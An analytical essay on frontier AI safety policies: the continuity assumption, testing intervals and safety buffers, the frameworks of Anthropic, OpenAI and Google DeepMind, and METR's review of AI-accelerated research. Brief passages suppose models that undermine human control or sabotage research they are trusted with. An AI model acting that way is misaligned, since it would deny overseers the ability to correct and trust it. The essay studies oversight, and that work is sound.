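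They can tolerate some sudden gains, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model might suddenly become good at one kind of task, but its other weaknesses would probably still limit the harm it could do.

Their evidence comes partly from the history of technology, where large jumps are rare, and partly from AI benchmarks. One study they cite could predict overall scores on two broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computation. That makes a leap from hopeless to expert unlikely, but a developer that expected a score of 50% and got 70% might still find that its model had already crossed a capability threshold.

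Scores on individual tasks are less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and the two they describe each involved about ten times as much computation. Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a task. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If its success rate on each step rises from 70% to 90% and then to 97%, its chance of solving the problem rises from about 3% to 35% and then to 74%. Scoring each step separately would make progress look smoother. But Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about solving the whole problem, and that researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

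Mowshowitz called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already looked like jumps, at least to outsiders, and Mowshowitz expected more jumps once AI was helping to improve AI. Even if an AI's ability rises smoothly, its behavior can change suddenly when a strategy that used to fail starts to work.

In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They consider threshold effects the strongest argument for future jumps, but reply that other technologies have thresholds too, and jumps in overall progress are still rare. Thousands of researchers divide the work of improving AI into many smaller problems. If all of these have to be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can replace progress on another, the total is a sum of many small gains and tends to be smooth. Shah and colleagues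 add that the severe harms they worry about require complex plans, so a model would have to perform reliably to carry them out.

This argument gives more support to the claim that capabilities will grow smoothly than to the claim that risk will. An attacker who can easily try again does not need a reliable model. If a model finds a serious software flaw in 2% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of finding at least one. Shah and colleagues note that sampling many answers is remarkably effective at producing a correct one. Their point about reliability applies mainly to plans that have to work the first time.

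The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz described the dispute as "talking price", meaning that they differ over how large a jump would be too large and how heavily the plan relies on avoiding one. Shah and colleagues don't say how many jumps would be too many. Mowshowitz was content for Google to plan mostly for smooth progress if it also had a simpler plan for a sudden leap, which would settle in advance who could raise the alarm and what would happen next. This seems right, because such a plan would take little effort and would make the company less dependent on an assumption it cannot be sure of. In a podcast interview with Wiblin in December 2025, Shah still expected to see problems coming and thought researchers could already work on the main challenges, such as supervising superhuman systems.

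### The speed-up of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which bears on the continuity assumption (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in the trend in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast.

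Fast progress alone does not violate the continuity assumption, since Shah and colleagues set no limit on progress per year. They would count a drastic acceleration as a jump only if capabilities grew faster than the inputs. Steady growth in computation would not explain the faster fall in loss. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation removes about the same fraction of the loss that further training could still remove, so the yearly improvement should shrink. Either the inputs grew faster or OpenAI became better at using them.

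In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offered an explanation that involves both. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. If so, progress may have been fairly continuous relative to OpenAI's accumulated research, but a safety team testing the models would still have seen an unusually large improvement from one model to the next. Continuity relative to inputs is enough for iterative testing only if the developer turns those inputs into new models at a fairly steady rate.

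The loss data also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that OpenAI had tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted this. A bigger problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

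A model's loss can hide a large gain in capability when it stays flat and exaggerate one when it falls. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's observation that two broader capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. Earlier speed-ups were also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. The evidence so far looks more like faster progress than a leap in general capability.

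Faster progress can still make the plan fail. Suppose a safety team takes three months to test a model, find a problem and fix it. If AI progress becomes seven times as fast, AI will advance as much in those three months as it used to in 21 months. The team can keep up only if its own work also becomes about seven times as fast.

Shah and colleagues expect AI to provide this help. In the near term, they think it will speed up safety research and capabilities research at roughly similar rates, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets, but they admit that the longer-term balance is hard to predict. Their expectation is another permissive assumption, and they offer much less evidence for it than for continuity. It is also less plausible for some parts of the work than for others. AI might run a month of safety experiments in a day, but a board would still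 need time to understand the results and decide whether to stop a project.

Pachocki proposed a way to rely less on such assumptions. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would then control the pace of progress instead of hoping that it left them enough time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica notes the resulting risk that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Loss is therefore useful for tracking the speed of pretraining, but it is a poor predictor of which dangerous ability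 will come next.

### What other developers assume

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published a similar list in *The Checklist* (2024). Bowman assumed that AI able to do any remote job was possible and would probably arrive within the decade, that AI could go well beyond human level, and that it could greatly speed up AI research. He thought each assumption was plausible enough to take seriously when planning, though not certain.

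That standard suits most of Bowman's list, because those assumptions call for more preparation. It would be too weak for continuity, which is not on the list. It is also rather weak for his assumption that business, politics and culture would not be wildly different when such AI arrived. A plan that relies on existing laws and institutions could fail if the assumption proved false.

OpenAI has stated a version of the continuity assumption. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive in a single sudden moment, and so had treated early models such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. It now saw the first such AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and planned to make each system safe by learning from the one before.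 This plan relies on the gaps between systems staying small enough for the lessons from one to apply to the next. By November 2026, according to Lorica, Pachocki thought a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027.

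## Growth-rate assumptions in testing intervals and safety buffers

Any developer that tests its models at intervals is making an assumption, even if nobody has written it down, about how much more capable the models may become between tests. If the tests are too far apart, a model could pass one comfortably and become dangerous before the next.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for testing for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, so that effective compute would have to grow sixfold to take a model from the warning level to the dangerous one.

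Anthropic made the safety buffer larger than the testing interval because a model could easily overshoot the warning level before anyone noticed. Models come in discrete sizes, and serious tests are slow because testers may have to fine-tune the model first. The larger buffer would let training continue safely while the tests ran.

### The worst case in months

Suppose a model scores just under the warning level. Training continues until effective compute has grown fourfold, and the next test sets off the warning. That growth has used a factor of 4 of the sixfold buffer, which leaves 6/4 = 1.5, so the model will be dangerous if effective compute grows by another 50%.

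The margin would usually be larger. If the warning level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the median model will be 2x past it when the warning comes, which leaves a margin of 3x.

Turning these factors into time requires a growth rate. A footnote in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy supplies an illustrative one, in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year and effective compute therefore grows 9x. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of k is

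12 × ln k / ln G months

At 9x growth a year, the fourfold interval lasts about 7.6 months and the last factor of 1.5 takes about 2.2 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, one year brings two years' worth of growth at the old rate (9 × 9 = 81x), and both times halve.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy contains a higher estimate of about 35x a year on average from 2018 to 2024. That figure is the product of 4.2x from computation, 2.8x from better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3x from post-training, meaning improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools.

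| Growth in a year | Time to grow 4x | Time to grow the last 1.5x | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 7.6 months | 2.2 months | 3x |
| 35x | 4.7 months | 1.4 months | 5.9x |
| 81x | 3.8 months | 1.1 months | 9x |

When growth speeds up, a schedule based on compute requires tests more often because each fourfold increase arrives sooner, but the time testers need does not shrink in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that testing and the resulting decision should ideally take no more than about a month. Effective compute will grow by less than 1.5x in that month as long as yearly growth stays below 1.5^12, or about 130x. At 81x a year, it would grow by about 1.44x in a month, so the results would still arrive just in time.

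A testing schedule set by the calendar doesn't adjust to the growth rate. With a 6x buffer and a test every six months, a model just under the warning level would become dangerous before its next test if growth exceeded 36x a year (6^2). Allowing a month for the testing lowers the limit to about 22x (6^(12/7)). The schedule would work at 9x a year, which is threefold growth in six months, but not at 81x, which is ninefold.

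This comparison leaves out that Anthropic never relied on a six-month test alone to catch growth from larger training runs. In 2024, it adopted a six-month interval for post-training improvements and kept the fourfold rule. The calculation also assumes steady growth and a single dangerous level, though a model's coding skills might improve much faster than its biology skills. The 9x rate excludes post-training.

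The buffer was also too small to give Anthropic time to build new safeguards. In the worst case, with growth of 9x a year, a month of testing would leave about five weeks to build them. The 2023 policy dealt with this by requiring Anthropic to pause training if the safeguards were not ready, a commitment the company has since dropped. Without a pause, the buffer would also have to cover the time to build them. If they took a year to build after the month of testing, the buffer would have to be 4 × 9^(13/12), or about 43x, with growth of 9x a year, and about 470x with growth of 81x a year.

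Testing more often would leave more time for testing, but it could not replace a pause. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it might test at every doubling of effective compute once models became more dangerous. With the same 6x buffer, this would leave a factor of 3 in the worst case. If effective compute grew 9x a year, that would give six months instead of 2.2 months.

### From a fixed buffer to a judgement

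In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months. According to the policy's changelog, testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. This is a sensible reason, since a frequent test is of little use if it misses a dangerous skill. But the change was permissive, because it assumed that six months of post-training improvements would be small enough to go untested.

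Anthropic measured post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. At its later rough estimate of 3x a year, post-training would add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If a model also gained almost 4x from pretraining between tests, the total would be about 5.3x after three months and 6.9x after six. Only the three-month total would fit within a 6x buffer. This calculation counts post-training separately, as the later policy did, but the 2023 definition of effective compute already included fine-tuning improvements.

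Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision. It said the science of testing was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require. Such predictions are difficult because the buffer is a multiple of compute, while the tests produce scores. In 2023, Anthropic set one threshold at 50% success on tasks related to whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. To place a warning 6x below that threshold, testers would have to know what score a model would get with one sixth of the effective compute needed to reach it. They could estimate this by testing smaller models, but only if scores rose predictably with compute.

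In place of the buffer, Anthropic required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Staff also had to forecast informally how much the scores would rise before the next round of testing as a result of further training and better elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model, for example through prompting, fine-tuning or extra tools). If the staff couldn't make the argument, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an extra test, or hold further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was only just below a threshold.

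These rules were more cautious than the old ones in one respect, because uncertainty about a model now counted against it. But they were harder for outsiders to check. The 6x figure may have been wrong, but anyone could compare it with a growth rate and see when it would fail, whereas "far enough" provides no number to compare. Anthropic could have made the new rules somewhat easier to check by publishing a range for the buffer and the growth it expected before the next test.

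In February 2026, Anthropic changed the policy again, replacing the fourfold rule with regular public Risk Reports. It now publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Since July 2026, each report has described the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information in one report could be about seven months old by the time the next appears. In that time, effective compute would grow about 3.6x at a rate of 9x a year, or about 13x at 81x a year. Anthropic can test more often than it publishes, so it may have more recent information than the public does.

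The company says it wants the reports to stay "applicable over several months", which assumes a rate of growth without stating it. To protect against faster growth, it also promises analyses between reports. It will publish one when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Because events trigger these analyses, they can come sooner when progress speeds up. For models in internal use, timely publication also depends on staff recognising the greater risks promptly, because the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when it starts using the model.

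### How the other developers schedule their tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies cover how often to test. Their current rules for when to test rely mostly on events and judgement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Staff check for this by comparing model versions after post-training runs, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. In the framework's February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with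 any that might represent an exceptional advance.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert threshold is meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so choosing it requires a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. The company says it may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer below the critical level is no longer adequate. This is close to a signpost for the growth assumption, but the framework gives neither the size of the buffer nor the rate of progress that would make it inadequate, so outsiders cannot tell when the assumption has failed.

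Google DeepMind can also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if further analysis shows that the model is still far from the critical level. Some provision like this is necessary because a warning that comes years too early would otherwise be very disruptive. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed for warnings that came too early, but the company had to write new tests and update the policy before it could resume training, which made it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

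OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI therefore built automated tests that could keep up, while continuing slower studies led by experts. This approach assumes that the automated tests will detect when a model needs closer study. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for models that reach the more dangerous Critical threshold. A model reaching High therefore gives OpenAI some warning to prepare for Critical, although the gap between the two has no fixed size in compute or months.

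| Developer | When it tests or reports | Early warning | Models in internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months, and extra analyses for significantly more capable models | Judgement, with no fixed buffer | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk |
| OpenAI | Frequent automated tests and slower expert studies | The High level comes before Critical | Safeguards during development at Critical |
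| Google DeepMind | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and after material improvements | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | Safeguards for some high-risk uses, but not against misuse |

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if post-training changes what a model can do, or if connecting the model to other systems increases the risk. This second requirement matters more when progress is fast because, like the fourfold rule, it is triggered by change rather than by a fixed date.

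### Sudden jumps

A safety buffer can absorb only a limited sudden gain in capability. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a gain equivalent to more than a 1.5x increase in effective compute could carry a model past the dangerous level in the worst case, while in the median case it would take more than 3x. Testing twice as often would not catch a jump that happened entirely between two tests, but it would leave more of the buffer to absorb it.

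Scheduled tests can also miss a jump in capability if the developer measures growth in the wrong way. In 2023 Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures of capability such as a model's loss on test text. But a model can gain a lot from reinforcement learning without its pretraining loss changing, and a fourfold rule based on that loss alone would not trigger a new test. The three-month rule would eventually catch the gain, which is a good reason to use both. By 2025 Anthropic planned to track performance on data more closely related to the dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, but it still described how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

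OpenAI had a surprise of this kind in August 2026. After expert assessments and a few days of internal tests on its unreleased model Astra, the company concluded it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

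Astra may have had this ability for some time before anyone tested for it, so the speed of the discovery does not prove that the ability appeared suddenly. The difference matters little for planning, because OpenAI needed safeguards for Critical models during development, and it learned that Astra needed them after development had begun.

### Better elicitation after release

A released model can become more dangerous as users get better at elicitation, even if its developer does no further training. If these improvements amount to 3x a year, a model that starts just under the warning level will take about 20 months to use up a 6x buffer. Retesting every three or six months would give the developer several chances to notice before then.

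If the original testers missed improvements worth a factor of 3, only a factor of 2 of the buffer is left, and it will last less than eight months. Anthropic therefore said in 2023 that it would test with close to its best elicitation techniques. If it later found that a released model could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities, it would stop selling the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawal unnecessary.

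Retesting works as a remedy only while the developer controls the model. If someone steals it, retesting can reveal a danger that the developer can no longer remove. In 2025, Anthropic therefore told its testers to allow for improvements that a thief or a customer might make in the months after testing, though it acknowledged that these were very difficult to estimate.

Google DeepMind also assumes that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, so it makes its tests more conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does. It can therefore use its own progress in automating research as evidence of what its models can do. This is reasonable for models that stay inside the company, but less so for a stolen model used by a well-funded rival with different methods.

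### Internal use before testing

Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent harm from a model that staff are already using. Suppose employees use a new model for three months before the company releases it. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows about 1.7x in those three months. If it grows 81x a year, it triples. If the company keeps training the model while employees use it, they could end up using a version well beyond the last one anyone assessed.

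Google DeepMind's framework allows for tests at various points in development but guarantees a full assessment only before external release. Its misuse safeguards apply to external releases because the company assumes its own staff are much less likely than the public to misuse a model. That assumption doesn't address the risk that the model itself behaves badly, so Google DeepMind also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses of models that could automate AI research or that show early signs of being able to undermine human control. It has to test models before such use begins to identify the ones that meet these criteria.

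OpenAI faces the same problem with its Critical level, because it can apply the required safeguards during development only if it knows a model needs them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. It slowed training to strengthen safeguards and said it would extend the Preparedness Framework.

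In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews come early enough to affect internal use, but a model can change a great deal during a single training run, so OpenAI also has to decide how far a run may go before someone tests the model again.

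## Anthropic's automated-research threshold, met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met one of its own capability thresholds. It based this decision on what it expected of future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. Anthropic was making a prediction, whereas OpenAI adopted a planning assumption when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the ability out.

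The threshold concerns AI that automates research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries about fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where very fast research could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now it assesses only AI research, which suits the strengths of today's models and is easier to judge. AI research also matters most for planning, because if it sped up enough, every other danger the policy covers could arrive sooner than the company had prepared for.

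### Two routes to the threshold

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons probably related to automation.

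For acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI's overall capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from hiring more people or buying more computers. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

These conditions require different amounts of evidence. The role of automation only has to be plausible, which is the standard for a cautious assumption, but Anthropic has to expect the doubling itself. A company that saw a 30% chance of doubled progress would not expect it, even if that chance were more than enough to justify preparing. Because the threshold depends on what Anthropic expects, the company can act before progress doubles, but only if it thinks the doubling is likely.

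Doubling progress is a demanding standard. The policy warns that it is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why it takes much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

In the policy's example, effective compute has to grow 81x in a year instead of 9x. If computation still grows by its usual 3x, algorithms have to become 27x as efficient instead of 3x. That is three years of progress at the usual rate (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before, which is the top of Cotra's range of two to three times.

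Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E, matter equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(L × E)

With E fixed, doubling that speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The easy ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Similarly, Anthropic's staff said on average in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

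### The two baselines

Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. It also has to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such contributions.

Suppose Anthropic measures capabilities on an index, and the fastest sustained rise without much help from AI was 10 points a year. The company has since hired more people and bought more computers, so it would now expect 12 points a year without AI. Progress would have to reach double that, 24 points a year, to meet the threshold. A rise of 20 points a year would double the historical rate but miss the threshold, because the extra staff and computers would account for some of the increase.

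Now suppose good ideas have become harder to find, so Anthropic would expect only 4 points a year without AI but still gains 10 with it. Progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before.

Anthropic revised the policy in July 2026 partly to settle whether AI meets the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. It decided that this would not count, because progress may then continue at the same rate. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. Anthropic admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". It had already revised the definition in April.

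The July decision to leave the constant-rate case out of the research threshold is reasonable, because that threshold is about speed. But a company in that case would still depend on AI for most of its progress, and a model that did so much of the work would have many chances to sabotage it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers models that AI companies rely on heavily. The July decision is safe only if Anthropic applies this separate threshold strictly.

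### The February and August reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR advised Anthropic to report more leading indicators, meaning measurements that change early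 enough to give warning.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic could not have used this later evidence to justify releasing the model. Outsiders also could not fully check Anthropic's original argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

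Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. The report rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to show further improvement. Anthropic also described an internal "Model 2", which seemed more powerful than its best public model and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by its public releases would therefore have underestimated it.

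In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend was continuing.

The private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If normal growth is 9x a year, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would be about 76x a year, compared with 81x for an exact doubling. No available measurement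 could reliably distinguish these two rates. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Anthropic was right not to declare the threshold met, because the policy's standard is that a doubling is expected, not just plausible. However, readers of the public report could not tell how close the judgement was.

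### METR's measurement of the speed-up

METR published its review on 5 November together with a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

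METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the following estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
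|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

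METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025. Progress measured against that period can appear to double too easily, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. Including the unreleased models' scores, however, made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

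METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but it was much less sure how much was due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

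The 80% estimate affects whether progress had doubled in the sense Anthropic's policy requires. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the other causes would have raised the rate to 1.2 times the old one, so progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI. For progress to be double that expected rate, with AI still supplying 80% of the increase, it would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate. This calculation divides the credit simply, and the causes may be hard to separate in practice, but it shows that METR's central estimate can be right without the threshold having been met.

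Cotra read the same evidence differently and concluded on 6 November that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra compared recent progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. The conclusion is defensible on that comparison, since METR judged overall that progress had about doubled. It is weaker if recent progress is compared with what Anthropic would now expect without AI.

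The remaining condition, that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration, is about the future. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can see only the conclusion. Cotra's reasoning also gives some reason for doubt. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace, and the acceleration could stop even while AI continues to improve.

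### The filing and the system card

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for its initial public offering. Zinner traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing the overall pace of its progress and its expectations for future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

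The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest released model, is dated one day before this last filing. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true because the system card assesses one model, while the filing concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving from one to the next. Mythos 5.2 could fall well short of replacing the company's researchers and still help them build its successors much faster. The filing also covers models that did not yet exist, so Anthropic could expect progress to double without believing that any existing model had already doubled it.

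A prospectus is an unusual place to announce a safety decision. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies have a legal incentive not to mislead investors in such documents, which is some reason to trust what Anthropic wrote. But investors may see faster progress as a reason to buy, so readers cannot assume that Anthropic's forecast leaned toward caution, as a safety team's might.

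### Acting before the measurements arrive

The main advantage of relying on expectations is that Anthropic can decide earlier. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in the filing that much of its evidence on acceleration came from "lagging indicators". A benchmark can measure a model only after researchers have built it, and a change in the trend may become clear only after several models. By then, staff may already have spent months using the newest model to build the next. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure that progress had doubled, it would have made the decision after much of the research the decision was supposed to govern.

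A rule that relied on the public evidence available to people outside the company would have taken effect even later. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of internal models made that argument hard to defend.

Some recent forecasts underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. A rule that depends on a company's expectations gives no early warning if the company underestimates the speed-up. This is a good reason to keep "observe" in the rule alongside "expect", so that measurements can still trigger it when the forecast is too low.

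Acting on a lower probability would also have given Anthropic more time. Treating METR's confidence interval as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the index was rising at least twice as fast as before. That is too low for Anthropic to "expect" a doubling on this evidence alone. But if being unprepared were nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, a 10% chance would be enough to justify preparing. Under a rule triggered by a plausible doubling, Anthropic would have had to act on its own private report in August. Almost four months passed between 15 July, the date that report covered, and the November filing. If progress was twice as fast as before, that period brought as much improvement as nearly eight months at the old rate.

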